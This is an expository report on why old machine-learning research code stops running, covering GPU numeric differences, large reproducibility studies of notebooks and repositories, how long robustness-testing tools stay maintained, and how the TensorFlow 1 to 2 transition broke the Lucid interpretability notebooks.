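Reduced precision on newer cards particularly affects code from 2021. PyTorch 1.8 to 1.11 calculates in full float32 on a V100 but uses TF32 on an A100, even when the script is unchanged, and shows no message. Setting `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_tf32` to false restores full precision for matrix multiplication, and setting `torch.backends.cudnn.allow_tf32` to false does the same for convolutions.

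Even at full precision, two cards can give different results because they add numbers in a different order and round after each addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum into parts that it adds in parallel, and NVIDIA's libraries choose the split partly according to the card.

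Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven float32 matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with identical software. None gave identical results on all three cards. The largest differences were between 0.3 and 5 millionths of the size of the output.

Such differences are far too small to affect most interpretability measurements. If switching off an attention head lowers the model's score for the right word from 14 to 13.5, a difference of a few millionths will not change the conclusion. These differences can matter when an experiment subtracts nearly equal activations, or when it turns a continuous number into a choice, such as which word comes next or whether a feature counts as active.

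Generated text is the clearest case, because one different word changes everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes, always choosing the most probable next token. In one example, "know" was more probable than "have" by about six percentage points in one setup, while "have" was ahead by 0.01 in another. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve setups, or about three of the test's 30 questions. In float32 the variation disappeared. The type of GPU was only one of three things they varied, so it can't account for the whole spread.

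A rerun can also give different results for reasons that only appear to be hardware effects. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their runs extended past midnight, the date change made up to 37.6 percent of prompts give different outputs on different GPUs. Anyone rerunning an experiment years later should first set the prompt to a fixed date.

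The 2021 group can measure the remaining noise by running the unmodified model on both the CPU and the GPU, or on two cards, and comparing the activations it wants to study. If an effect is many times larger than that difference, the group can rule out noise as the cause. To confirm a smaller effect, it needs higher precision or more examples.

### CPU, old card, rebuilding or porting

Running on the CPU avoids both the driver and the missing kernels, and it is fast enough for small models. The smallest GPT-2 takes up about half a gigabyte in float32. Processing a text of the maximum length takes roughly 300 billion operations, or three seconds on a processor that manages 100 billion per second. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 28 gigabytes and more than two minutes for the same text. The essay on code rot objects that much deep-learning code is too slow on a CPU, which is true of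 training and of large models.

Scripts that send everything to the GPU need small edits before they can run on the CPU. PyTorch's documentation for version 1.7 already recommended including an option to disable CUDA, and tools with that option may need no edits. Running on the CPU won't work if the tool depends on a library that has only GPU kernels.

Renting an old card is the better choice when the experiment is too large for a CPU or needs to reproduce the original numbers, because the code and the PyTorch version can stay unchanged. A T4 or V100 suits packages from 2021, and an A100 suits those compiled with CUDA 11. But the supply of old cards is shrinking, and cloud providers are likely to retire the V100 when its driver support ends in 2028.

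Rebuilding PyTorch for a different card works better when a new PyTorch is built for an old card than when an old PyTorch is built for a new one. The developers publish instructions for the first case and keep testing that the code compiles with CUDA 12.6. An old PyTorch may not compile with the CUDA version that a new card requires. One engineer tried to build PyTorch 2.5.0 for a Blackwell card, a gap of only a few months, and reported in *Request for Official CUDA and PyTorch Support for RTX 5080/5090 (sm_120)* that problems continued even after patching the build files. With PyTorch 1.8 the gap is several years. Before rebuilding, it is worth checking whether PyTorch offers the same version for a newer CUDA.

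Porting the code to a current PyTorch is the only one of these options that also prepares it for newer models, and it sometimes takes little work. Amir, a user of the brain-imaging tool NextBrain, could not run it on a cluster with H100s. The developers of a similar tool had fixed the same problem by updating their PyTorch dependency, but NextBrain's users were still waiting for such a release months after Amir first asked. No one will release an update for an abandoned tool, so the new group has to deal with the library changes itself.

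The group can use a CPU to check its port of the GPT-2 repository. It can run the old code there with the original library versions, save the activations and final numbers, and compare them with those from the ported version on the H100. The group can then tell a rounding difference from a mistake in the port.

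## How much published machine-learning code still runs?

Researchers who rerun published code in bulk usually find that most of it fails. Success rates range from 8 percent for notebooks behind biomedical papers to 62 percent for a small set of machine-learning repositories, counting those that ran only after repairs to their environment. The studies cover different kinds of code and use different definitions of success, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

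### 12,106 notebooks that once worked

The Kaggle study comes closest to isolating software rot, because every notebook in it had run on Kaggle's machines and received a score. Jin and colleagues began with 51,743 notebooks from 75 competitions, the oldest from September 2016. They kept the 12,106 Python notebooks that had finished within ten minutes and used only the competition's own data, then reran them in a recent version of Kaggle's container image. Missing data, or code that worked only on its author's laptop, can therefore explain few of the failures.

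In the version of the paper published in October 2026, 3,171 notebooks (26 percent) reproduced their original score. Each notebook ran up to ten times. If its score varied between runs, the team applied a t-test, which compares the distance between the average score and the original one with the scatter of the runs:

t = (x̄ − x₀) / (s/√n)

Here x̄ is the average of n runs, x₀ is the original score and s is the standard deviation. The notebook counts as reproduced unless the difference is significant, which for ten runs means t is above about 2.26 or below about −2.26. If every run gives the same score, s is zero and the test doesn't work, so the team then accepted any score within 10 percent of the original.

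Together, the two rules can give odd results. Suppose a notebook once scored 0.875, and ten reruns average 0.874 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The notebook fails, with a t of −3.2, although the difference hardly matters. If all ten reruns scored 0.8 instead, it would pass. Small differences are likely even after a perfect rerun, because the team had to grade on substitute test data.

The table shows the outcomes in the current environment and in a second experiment with older library versions.

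| Outcome | Current environment | Older versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, no errors | 1,271 | 972 |
| Original score despite errors | 1,900 | 515 |
| Different score | 2,046 | 2,717 |
| No valid file of predictions | 6,592 | 7,313 |
| Timed out or saved no output | 297 | 224 |
| Environment could not be built | – | 365 |

Only 43 percent of the notebooks pass even if every notebook that produced a valid file of predictions counts as a success, so the choice of rule can't change the result much.

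In a sample of 368 notebooks that a language model later revised, the team attributed 55 percent of the original crashes to libraries and 39 percent to other parts of the environment. Most of these crashes happened early, 57 percent while the notebook was setting up its environment and another 22 percent while it was preparing the data. Of the 1,907 notebooks in the full set that ran without error, a third still failed to reproduce their score.

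These counts depend on the setup. The paper's first version, from February 2026, covered 12,720 notebooks, used only the 10 percent threshold, and put the share that reproduced at 35.4 percent. It also counted twice as many error-free runs as the published version. The scoring rule does not affect whether a notebook raises an error, so something else must also have changed between versions.

### Guessing the old versions

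The natural remedy is to run each notebook with the library versions of its time, which developers call backporting. Kaggle's old images would contain those versions, but images more than two years old are no longer available. Jin and colleagues therefore wrote a program to guess the versions. It reads a notebook's import statements, looks up each library's release history, and picks the newest version that came out before the notebook's submission date. It picks the Python version in much the same way. A notebook from October 1, 2021 gets Python 3.9, because Python 3.10 came out three days later.

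With the guessed versions, 1,487 notebooks (12 percent) reproduced their score. Outright failures rose from 297 to 589. In 365 of the 589, the program could not build an environment because libraries conflicted, old wheels were no longer available or the installation took more than 30 minutes.

The number of error-free runs hardly changed, at 1,851. Four-fifths of the decline came from notebooks that raised errors but still reached their original score, which fell from 1,900 in the current environment to 515 in the older one. Presumably their original errors were in nonessential code such as plotting, and the older environment broke something the predictions depended on.

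The method selects the newest version available on a given date, but the author often had an older one. For a Google Colab notebook from February 2023, it would choose XGBoost 1.7, although Colab still supplied version 0.90, which accepted labels numbered 1 to 7. Kaggle also selects versions for its users, so similar mismatches are likely there.

The program also assigns dates only to libraries that a notebook imports directly. The installer chooses the versions of the others, so an old PyTorch can again be installed with NumPy 2. The team's RTX A6000 graphics card may have caused further failures, because it is too new for PyTorch packages compiled with CUDA 10.2.

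A list of exact versions that the author saved at the time would avoid the first two problems but not the third. The experiment is good evidence against guessing versions from dates, but it doesn't show how well recorded versions would have worked. Jin and colleagues advise against backporting as a general fix. They had language models change the code instead, which restored the original score in 40 to 45 percent of the notebooks they tried.

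In the February version of the paper, backporting left the share of reproduced notebooks almost unchanged, at 35.1 percent, while outright failures rose from 345 to 699. Backporting showed no benefit in either version, but how much harm it did is uncertain.

### Research repositories

A Kaggle notebook is a single file that uses data supplied by the competition. A research repository usually has many files, its own instructions and sometimes a trained model, so more can go wrong. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) tried to run 39 research repositories, mainly to test whether the checks that come with a repository would detect changes to the experiment.

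Mutation testing makes one deliberate change to a program and reruns its checks. Shulepov used four changes:

- increasing a random seed by one
- loosening an exact version requirement, so that "package==version" becomes "package>=version"
- splitting data into training and test sets without keeping the proportions of the classes equal
- increasing by one the number of parts in a cross-validation, a procedure that tests a model on each part of the data in turn

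The test makes sense only if the unchanged code runs first, which it did in 13 of the 39 repositories. Shulepov chose the code revision and the command to run before executing anything, and did not replace repositories that failed, so the figure does not come from selecting easy cases.

Shulepov then tried to restore 18 of the failed repositories without editing their source code or weakening the checks. This worked for 11, bringing the total that ran to 24. The obstacles included removed functions, packages without compatible builds, undocumented requirements and assumptions about hardware. The 15 repositories that never ran included SimCSE, a Princeton tool that turns sentences into vectors, and DetectGPT, a method for recognizing machine-written text. Restoration worked much better here than in the Kaggle experiment, perhaps because each repository was repaired individually rather than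 by a general rule.

Shulepov ran a documented example in 11 repositories and a documented experiment in 11 others. All of the examples eventually worked, but only 3 of the experiments did. Many of the examples are short demonstrations from general-purpose libraries such as imbalanced-learn and TensorLy, whereas the experiments are closer to what a group reviving old research would want to run. Eleven experiments are too few to estimate a success rate for such code, and Shulepov warns against applying the results to machine-learning repositories in general.

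The checks detected 2 of 23 changes. Both were loosened version requirements that installed a newer library, after which the program failed. Two other loosened requirements also installed newer versions but caused no visible failure. In a 24th case, the loosened requirement installed the same version as before, so there was nothing to detect.

The checks detected none of the changed seeds, data splits or cross-validations. Shulepov had classified the checks of 29 repositories in advance. In 22, the check only required the program to finish without an error, and none compared a result with reference outputs, the saved results of a known good run. A passing check in an old repository usually shows only that the program runs to the end.

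A larger study covers software engineering, a neighboring field whose papers often include machine-learning code. In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) tested 100 packages of code and data from papers published between 2015 and 2024 at ICSE, the field's leading conference. Two developers with more than 12 years of experience each spent about 650 hours on the packages. They got 40 to run completely and 24 partly. Of the 40, only 13 needed no changes, and 14 reproduced the paper's results.

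A second expert developer retried all 37 packages that the first had failed on and changed the outcome for only one, by finding a missing parameter. One of the successes initially stopped with a "division by zero" error, and it took five hours to find out that the Docker command in its instructions lacked the option that gives the program access to the GPU.

Packages with better documentation were much more likely to run. Muttakin and colleagues could run 79 percent of the packages that specified the system, the dependencies and their versions, but only 8 percent of those that specified none of the three. Authors who document their code well probably also write better code, so documentation may not explain the whole difference.

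### Code that never ran anywhere else

Some code that fails today would have failed on someone else's computer the day it was published. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar, 2025) reports that 81.5 percent of 42,546 notebooks from GitHub repositories with at least four stars failed when run. The two most common causes were missing input files and missing modules.

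One of these notebooks, a lesson on random forests, stopped in the second of its 24 cells because the repository did not include Social_Network_Ads.csv. After a language model made up a file with suitable contents, all 24 cells ran. Another notebook called a function that it never defined. The saved output showed that the call had once worked, so the author had probably deleted the definition from the notebook while Python still had it in memory.

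Nguyen and colleagues consider about four-fifths of the failing notebooks potentially restorable, because they failed on a missing file, a missing module or cells in the wrong order. They fully restored only 5.4 percent. Running a notebook on invented data can show that it runs, but not that its results were right. Their categories also don't separate rot from carelessness, because a module may be missing if the author forgot to list it or if a later release removed it. The remaining fifth includes notebooks with attribute errors, a common sign that a library has changed.

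Code in R, a language for statistics, has similar problems. For *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022), Trisovic, Lau and colleagues ran about 9,000 R files that researchers had deposited in Harvard's Dataverse archive between 2010 and 2020. In a clean environment, 74 percent failed. The team then used a program to replace file paths that existed only on the author's computer, standardize text encodings and install missing libraries. Fixing these faults, most of which were unrelated to the code's age, reduced the failure rate to 56 percent.

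In ecology, *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers* reports that all the supplied code ran for 36 of 133 papers. Missing or misnamed files affected 45 papers, while 17 relied on deprecated R packages, which their developers no longer recommend or support. At least in this sample, file problems were more common than software rot.

João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues (2019) gathered the largest collection of notebooks, more than 860,000 from GitHub. According to *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, the collection included many prototypes and teaching exercises, and 208,323 of the notebooks, or 24 percent, ran to the end. Only 4 percent gave the same results as the original run, a figure that *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* also cites. Many such notebooks were never meant to be reused, so these low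 rates are a poor guide to code published with a paper.

### How fast does code break?

These percentages don't show how fast code breaks. Suppose Kaggle notebooks break at a constant rate and 26 percent still work. If they were all two years old, 49 percent of the surviving notebooks would break each year, since 0.51 × 0.51 is about 0.26. If they were all six years old, only 20 percent would break each year. Jin and colleagues do not report their results by age. A constant rate is also unlikely, because a release such as NumPy 2.0 can break many programs at once.

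Studies that compare code from different years find no steady decline with age. None of the four ICSE packages from 2015 and 2016 ran completely. The best year was 2021, with 8 of 11 packages running, but only 7 of 22 from 2024 ran, even though they were the newest. In the ecology study, the year made no measurable difference, but longer code was less likely to run. These comparisons don't separate the effect of age from changes in the code people write and how they share it. Newer code may, for example, have more dependencies or need larger GPUs.

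The ICSE data show a clearer trend in whether the files still exist. Of the 2015 papers that linked to code or data, 36 percent had a working link when Muttakin and colleagues checked, compared with 94 percent of those from 2024. A study that tests only the code it can still download therefore misses some of the losses among older papers.

Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, ran notebooks through the same procedure in 2021 and 2023. In the first run, 396 of 4,169 notebooks (9.5 percent) finished without an error. In the second, 1,203 of 15,817 (7.6 percent) did. The drop is weak evidence of decay because the collection had almost quadrupled, so most of the notebooks in the second run were not in the first. Within the 2023 run, notebooks from newer repositories did not generally do better than those from older ones.

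Among the notebooks that ran to completion in 2023, more than 90 percent of those with results identical to the originals were for Python 3.7 to 3.9, while most of those with different results were for Python 3.6 or 2.7. Age is only one possible explanation, because almost none of the notebooks with different results listed their dependencies.

No published study appears to have followed the same machine-learning code over several years. *How fast will my open source code break?*, a student project proposal from the research lab Mechmotum, describes a way to measure breakage without waiting years. The student would install a program with the dependencies of its release date, check that it runs, and then update the libraries in chronological order, testing after each step. When an update breaks the program, the student would return that library to its last working version and continue updating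 the others. The lab hypothesizes that the average script breaks within a year.

This method would date each failure and identify the library that caused it. It would measure only the effect of library updates, so lost data or weights would need a separate count. For machine-learning code, it would also require a GPU old enough to run the original environment.

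## How long do safety-testing tools stay maintained?

Researchers rarely record when old code stopped running, but Git, where most of them keep their code, records when somebody last changed it. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara et al., 2026) used these dates to find out how long developers had maintained 28 tools for testing robustness. A model is robust if it keeps giving good answers when noise or deliberate manipulation changes its input. A typical tool makes tiny changes to a photo that the model classifies correctly and checks whether the model's answer changes.

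### 28 tools and a 180-day rule

The team began with 11 tools from an earlier comparison. It then searched GitHub for 43 terms drawn from those tools' descriptions and code, found 334 more candidates and kept 17. A tool had to be documented, reusable and under an open-source license, so scripts that only reproduced one paper did not qualify. Part of the search ranked repositories by stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. The 28 tools are therefore probably better maintained than ordinary research code.

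A repository counted as active if somebody had committed a change to its main branch in the 180 days before January 21, 2026. Of the 28 tools, five were active, 22 were inactive, and one, Microsoft's PromptBench, was archived. Six of the inactive tools had commits in 2025 before the July 25 cutoff, so their developers may only have paused. But 12 of the 22 had their last commit in 2023 or earlier.

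### Estimating lifespans that have not ended

Averaging the lifespans of the 22 inactive tools would underestimate how long a tool typically stays active, because it leaves out the tools that are still active. Those tools' full lifespans are unknown, but they are at least as long as their current ages.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research, makes use of this partial information. It lines the tools up by age instead of calendar date. Each time a tool becomes inactive, the method multiplies the running estimate by the share of tools under observation at that age that stayed active:

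S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of tools that become inactive at a given age, nᵢ is the number under observation just before that age, and the product covers all such ages up to t. A tool that is still active counts in nᵢ until it reaches its current age, then drops out without being counted in dᵢ.

Owotogbe and colleagues left out PromptBench and began with 27 tools. They estimated that 92.44 percent of tools are still maintained after one year. This figure fits a sequence in which one tool stops being maintained, ASTRA-RL leaves the count, and then one of the remaining 25 tools stops, since 26/27 × 24/25 is 0.9244. ASTRA-RL, a tool from 2025, is still active but can't be observed past its current age. The estimate falls to 50 percent after 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years, and to 30.42 percent after five years.

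Tools became inactive faster as they got older. If the first-year rate had continued, about 67 percent (0.9244⁵) would still have been active after five years, rather than 30 percent. Part of this gap comes from the definition of inactivity. A tool becomes inactive 180 days after its last commit, so none can become inactive in its first half-year. If the first-year losses reflect only the second half-year, a constant rate would leave about 50 percent active after five years, still well above 30. The first-year rate is uncertain, however, because it seems to be based on only two tools.

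The paper also gives a second set of estimates without explaining how it differs from the first. Its median is 2.89 years, almost exactly 180 days shorter, so these figures probably date inactivity from the last commit. An estimated 85.7 percent of tools survived one year, and 62.3, 46.8, 29.8 and 25.5 percent survived two, three, four and five years. That means 14 percent of the tools stopped in the first year, followed by 27, 25, 36 and 14 percent of those remaining in each later year. The risk roughly doubled after the first year but did not rise steadily after that. Few tools were left to observe by the fifth year, so the drop to 14 percent means little.

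Tools for detecting unfair bias in models last about as long as robustness tools. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* that 53 percent of such projects became inactive within three years. Of the 61 tools they classified, 32.2 percent were active, compared with 18 percent of the robustness tools. The difference may be because Mim and colleagues used a trained classifier instead of a fixed 180-day rule.

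### CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Popularity is a poor guide to maintenance. CleverHans, an academic library for attacking models with manipulated inputs, has more than 6,400 GitHub stars, the most of any tool in the study. It began in 2016 and had 108 contributors, but its last commit was in 2023. Even so, 221 users gave it a star in 2025.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started, had 109 contributors, nearly the same number as CleverHans, and somewhat fewer stars. Yet it had four times as many commits and was still active in January 2026. Its developers took longer to close issues, averaging 173 days compared with 80 for CleverHans.

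One difference is that ART has a foundation behind it. IBM contributed it in 2020 to LF AI & Data, a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source AI projects, and in 2022 it reached the foundation's "graduated" stage. But the services that LF AI & Data lists for the project are program management, event coordination, legal help and marketing, not programming. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, IBM's own team leads development. The Linux Foundation counts contributors from 126 organizations but only three active maintainers who can merge changes. IBM's staff may therefore have mattered more than the foundation, but a comparison of two projects can't separate the effects of the staff and the foundation.

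Even ART, the best-known active tool in the study, had reached the limit for inactivity less than five months after the count. In June 2026, OpenTrain, a catalog of research code, listed ART's last update as December 12, 2025, 180 days earlier. A gap of half a year may not mean much for a toolbox that already contains 74 attacks and 37 defenses.

### Does work stop when the paper is finished?

The usual explanation for abandoned research code, that researchers drop it once the paper or grant is finished, fits code published with papers quite well. *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers* (Zhang, 2019) covered 1,798 repositories. Only 20 percent had a commit in the previous 90 days, and 44 percent had fewer than ten commits in total, which suggests many authors uploaded their code and never returned to it.

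Academic funding cycles explain the abandonment of robustness tools less well. If they were the main cause, company tools should do much better. In Owotogbe and colleagues' list, 2 of 7 company tools were active, compared with 3 of 20 academic ones. (Their text instead counts 5 company tools and 22 academic ones.) Company tools did better, as expected, but one active tool more or less would change the gap considerably, and most company tools were inactive too.

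CleverHans received commits over about seven years, much longer than a single paper takes. The group behind it still exists at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, with sponsors and new publications, according to CleverHans Lab's *Our mission*. One of its recent papers is about computer worms that use AI agents. A shift in the lab's interests is therefore a likelier reason that the commits stopped than closure or a total loss of funding, although a grant for the library may have ended.

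Two of the three active academic tools, SecML-Malware and SecML-Torch, come from the same group, PRALab. SecML-Malware dates from 2019, so it has been maintained for longer than an ordinary project lasts. A tool may survive as long as its authors keep needing it for their own experiments, regardless of who funds them. Nobody has tested this directly. A test would compare the date of each tool's last commit with the dates of its authors' papers and grants.

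### 18,247 scientific projects

Much larger samples are available for scientific software in general. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) used language models to identify 18,247 scientific projects from their README files and sort them into Hinsen's layers. It counted a project as abandoned if it had no commits in the last six months of the data, which ended in 2023.

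Within a 15-year window, the projects stayed active for 6.44 years on average. Code for a particular publication stayed active for 3.94 years, tools for one discipline for 6.52 and general scientific infrastructure for 7.44. This is the order one would expect from Hinsen's account.

These averages are higher than the robustness tools' median of 3.4 years partly because the team included only projects that had already survived their most vulnerable period. To exclude homework and code dumps, it required more than 300 commits, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity. Of 227,820 machine-learning projects listed on Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their code, 8,547 (less than 4 percent) met these criteria. Only 11 of the 28 robustness tools have more than 300 commits. A few very long-lived projects also usually raise a mean above the median.

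Malviya Thakur and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio for each project attribute to see which were associated with longer survival. The hazard ratio is the risk of abandonment at any given age for a project with the attribute, divided by the risk for an otherwise comparable project without it. If a share S of the projects without the attribute is still active at some age, the share for those with it is Sʰ, where h is the hazard ratio. The last column of the table gives Sʰ at the age when half of the projects without the attribute have stopped.

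| Attribute | Hazard ratio | Still active, instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure rather than code for one publication | 0.55 | 68% |
| Tool for one discipline rather than code for one publication | 0.66 | 63% |
| A core author with a US government address | 0.86 | 55% |
| README mentions a paper or funding | 0.90 | 54% |
| A core author with a .edu address | 1.08 | 47% |

Projects also lasted longer when they had more core authors or when more projects depended on them. These findings don't prove a cause. People may depend on a library because its developers maintain it well, and those users may in turn push the developers to continue.

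Academic projects fare only slightly worse than others, which is further evidence against blaming the funding cycle for most abandonment. The size of this difference may be inaccurate, because a .edu address mainly identifies American universities, and a project from Toronto would usually count as non-academic. The link between funding and longer maintenance is also weak, and the language model often reported a relevant paper or grant in a README where human readers found none.

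The scientific projects had an 8 percent lower risk of abandonment than 36,494 other open-source projects of similar size and age. This suggests that scientists are not unusually careless about maintenance, at least once a project has become substantial. Within the scientific group, however, computer science projects had the shortest average life of any field, at 5.74 years, and projects started more recently tended to stop at a younger age than earlier ones. Both findings point to shorter lives for AI safety tools, which are mostly recent computer science projects.

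### Do forks carry on the work?

Anyone can copy a public repository on GitHub and develop the copy, called a fork, without the original authors' permission. Other developers could in principle maintain an inactive tool this way. CleverHans, for example, has 1,400 forks.

Most forks contain no new work. *Towards a change taxonomy for machine learning pipelines* (Bhatia, Eghan and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,346 machine-learning research repositories and their 67,369 forks, using data from 2019, and found changes in only 9 percent of the forks. The rest may have served as bookmarks or backups. At that rate, about 126 of the CleverHans forks would contain changes.

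Of the forks with changes, 41.6 percent sent some back to the original repository, whose owners accepted about half of these proposals. The acceptance rate is uncertain because the figures for the number of proposals vary within the paper. In the samples that Bhatia and colleagues read, the changes that stayed in the forks mostly adapted the code to the user's own data, changed parameters or added features. Updates to dependencies, which help most against software rot, were mainly among the changes that users sent back. Other users get these updates only if someone merges them into the original repository, which doesn't happen once it is abandoned.

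People last forked the typical repository 2.6 years after its creation. This measures how long a repository attracts copies, not how long anyone works on them. Bhatia and colleagues did not check whether forks continued after the original had stopped, so we don't know how often a fork keeps an abandoned tool maintained. A group that wants to revive a particular tool can look for forks with commits later than the original's last one. Bug fixes made up only 11.4 percent of the changes that forks never returned to the original, but even these could save the group some work.

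### Inactive tools can work and active ones can break results

Owotogbe and colleagues did not run the tools, and they stress that an inactive one may be perfectly usable. Some software is simply finished. One of the attacks in CleverHans, the fast gradient sign method, fits in a line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the input, L measures the model's error, and ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each part of the input to increase that error. The method shifts every part by the small amount ε in that direction. The formula needs no updates, so the code needs updating only to counter software rot.

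A robustness tool can become misleading even if it still runs perfectly, because researchers keep inventing stronger attacks. A model that withstands every attack in a library from 2021 may fail against a newer attack. This matters less for repeating an old experiment than for checking whether a current model is safe.

Active development can also break scripts that rely on a tool. In July 2021, while CleverHans was still active, version 4.0.0 dropped support for TensorFlow 1. According to CleverHans Lab's *Releases*, the developers kept the old implementations in a separate directory, but a script that installed the latest version would no longer find them in their usual place. The project's README on Ecosyste.ms says users would get six months' warning before a change to the main library's interface. This rule didn't cover the tutorials, so code that people had used as the basis for experiments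 could change without notice.

Updates can also change results silently. The CleverHans developers advised researchers comparing their results with an earlier publication to install the version used there. They also asked researchers to report the version number, the attack and all its settings.

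## What happened to alignment and interpretability code written for TensorFlow 1?

When CleverHans dropped TensorFlow 1 in 2021, it still had active developers who could rewrite its attacks for newer libraries. Many research projects from the same years had nobody to do this. Google released TensorFlow 2.0 on September 30, 2019, and over time fewer environments could run code written for the older version. This affected Lucid, a library that shows what the neurons of an image model respond to, and the code OpenAI used to first train language models on human preferences. People outside the original teams revived both, using different methods and with varying success.

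### A graph first, results later

In TensorFlow 1, a line such as `c = a + b` creates a node in a graph, which is a plan of the calculation. The addition happens only when the program later runs the graph in a "session". TensorFlow 2 does the addition as soon as Python reaches the line, which is called eager execution. PyTorch also works this way.

A typical TensorFlow 1 script therefore runs its Python code once, to build the graph, and then runs the graph thousands of times. TensorFlow 2 removes this separation, so the same code can behave differently. TensorFlow's guide to the changes gives the example of a learning rate (the number that sets the size of each training step) defined as 1 divided by the step number. In version 1, the division is part of the graph, so the rate falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If someone moves the line to version 2 unchanged, Python does the division once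 and the rate stays at its first value. By step 1,000 the rate is a thousand times too high, and TensorFlow reports no error.

Random noise can freeze in the same way. If a model's setup code defines the noise added to its input, version 1 draws new noise every time the session runs, while version 2 draws it once and reuses it at every step. In another of the guide's examples, a script collects the model's errors in a list and adds them up. Version 1 fills the list once, but version 2 appends to it at every step, so the total includes the errors of all earlier steps.

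Sessions can also run just part of a graph. Some scripts use this to train two networks in turn, one that generates images and one that scores them. A direct translation to version 2 may update both networks at every training step.

Interpretability tools have an additional problem because they need to find particular intermediate results. TensorFlow 1 gives every result in the graph a name, and Lucid uses these names to find a model's layers. Eager execution doesn't create these names. TensorFlow 2 can still turn a function into a graph, but the names in that graph will probably differ from the old ones and aren't guaranteed to stay the same between versions.

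### What TensorFlow's upgrade tools could fix

Most TensorFlow 1 code runs on TensorFlow 2 after a two-line change that imports the `tensorflow.compat.v1` module and switches off the new behavior. TensorFlow's developers promise in their migration guide that the old functions in this module will continue to work for existing code. The exception is `tf.contrib`, a large collection of add-ons that version 2 removed. Scripts that use it need manual changes, though some of the add-ons moved to other packages.

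The developers also wrote a program, `tf_upgrade_v2`, that converts old function calls to new ones. Besides renaming functions, it adjusts calls whose arguments changed meaning. For example, `tf.nn.dropout(x, 0.2)` randomly sets some of the values in x to zero during training. In version 1, 0.2 is the share of values to keep, but in version 2 it is the share to drop, so the unconverted line would keep 80 percent of the values instead of 20. The converter rewrites the call so that it still keeps 20 percent.

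The converter can't recognize that a learning rate was supposed to change at every step, and TensorFlow's instructions describe it as only part of the migration. Even DeepLab, an image model in TensorFlow's own collection, still had errors after conversion that somebody had to fix by hand.

The recommended upgrade procedure is also a poor fit for abandoned research code. Developers are supposed to start with good automated tests, confirm that they pass under TensorFlow 1.15, and rerun them after each stage of the upgrade. Few of the repositories in Shulepov's study had checks that would detect a wrong result. TensorFlow 1.15 has no wheels for any Python version after 3.7, so anyone who starts the upgrade late must first rebuild an old environment.

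### Lucid loses its free host

Google released Lucid on March 6, 2018, together with an article in Distill, an online journal known for interactive explanations of machine learning. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, introduced the library as a successor to DeepDream, Google's earlier code for psychedelic images. Lucid makes feature visualizations, which are images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. It starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels:

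x ← x + η · ∇ₓa(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation, ∇ₓa(x) gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the activation, and η is the step size. The final image suggests what the neuron detects. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the Google team found neurons for buttons, patches of cloth and buildings. They also showed that detecting a floppy ear made the network more likely to classify the animal as a Labrador retriever or a beagle.

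Google published Colab notebooks that let readers reproduce the article's images by clicking a button, and advertised that this took no setup. Lucid eventually had notebooks for four Distill articles.

The notebooks used whatever version of TensorFlow Colab provided. Lucid's tutorial notebook installed exactly version 0.2.3 of Lucid but did not specify a version of TensorFlow. Lucid did not list TensorFlow as a dependency either. According to Lucid's README, TensorFlow came in separate packages for machines with and without a GPU, and requiring either one could cause a conflict with the copy a user already had. This was a good reason to leave TensorFlow out, but it meant that pinning Lucid did not protect the notebooks from changes in TensorFlow.

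When Colab made TensorFlow 2 the default, Lucid's maintainers told users to add the line `%tensorflow_version 1.x` before importing TensorFlow. This worked until Google removed support for TensorFlow 1 from Colab on August 11, 2022, according to Colab's release notes.

For a few months, users could still install TensorFlow 1.15 themselves because Colab ran Python 3.7. On December 6, 2022, Colab moved to Python 3.8, for which the oldest TensorFlow version pip could find was 2.2. Google let users fall back to the previous environment until the middle of the month. After that, the command to install TensorFlow 1.15 failed with an error that no matching version existed.

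By then Lucid depended on volunteers, who had said they did not support TensorFlow 2. Olah had left Google for OpenAI years earlier, but the repository stayed in TensorFlow's GitHub account. Ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow/lucid* lists the repository as archived, with 85 open issues, more than 4,600 stars, and a last change on February 6, 2023. The code is intact and should still run for someone who sets up TensorFlow 1 on their own machine, but the notebooks were meant for people who didn't want to do that.

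### A fork, a port and their condition

After Colab decided to drop TensorFlow 1, one volunteer forked the Lucid repository and modified it to run on TensorFlow 2. The fork is meant to restore the original notebooks with as few changes as possible. Its README lists the notebooks for all four Distill articles and a tutorial on applying Lucid to 27 vision models. It also repeats the original warning that volunteers can't offer much technical support. The README doesn't compare the fork's images with the originals, though users can roughly check them against the images in the articles. The fork lets Colab users run Lucid without TensorFlow 1, but it doesn't protect them from later Colab upgrades.

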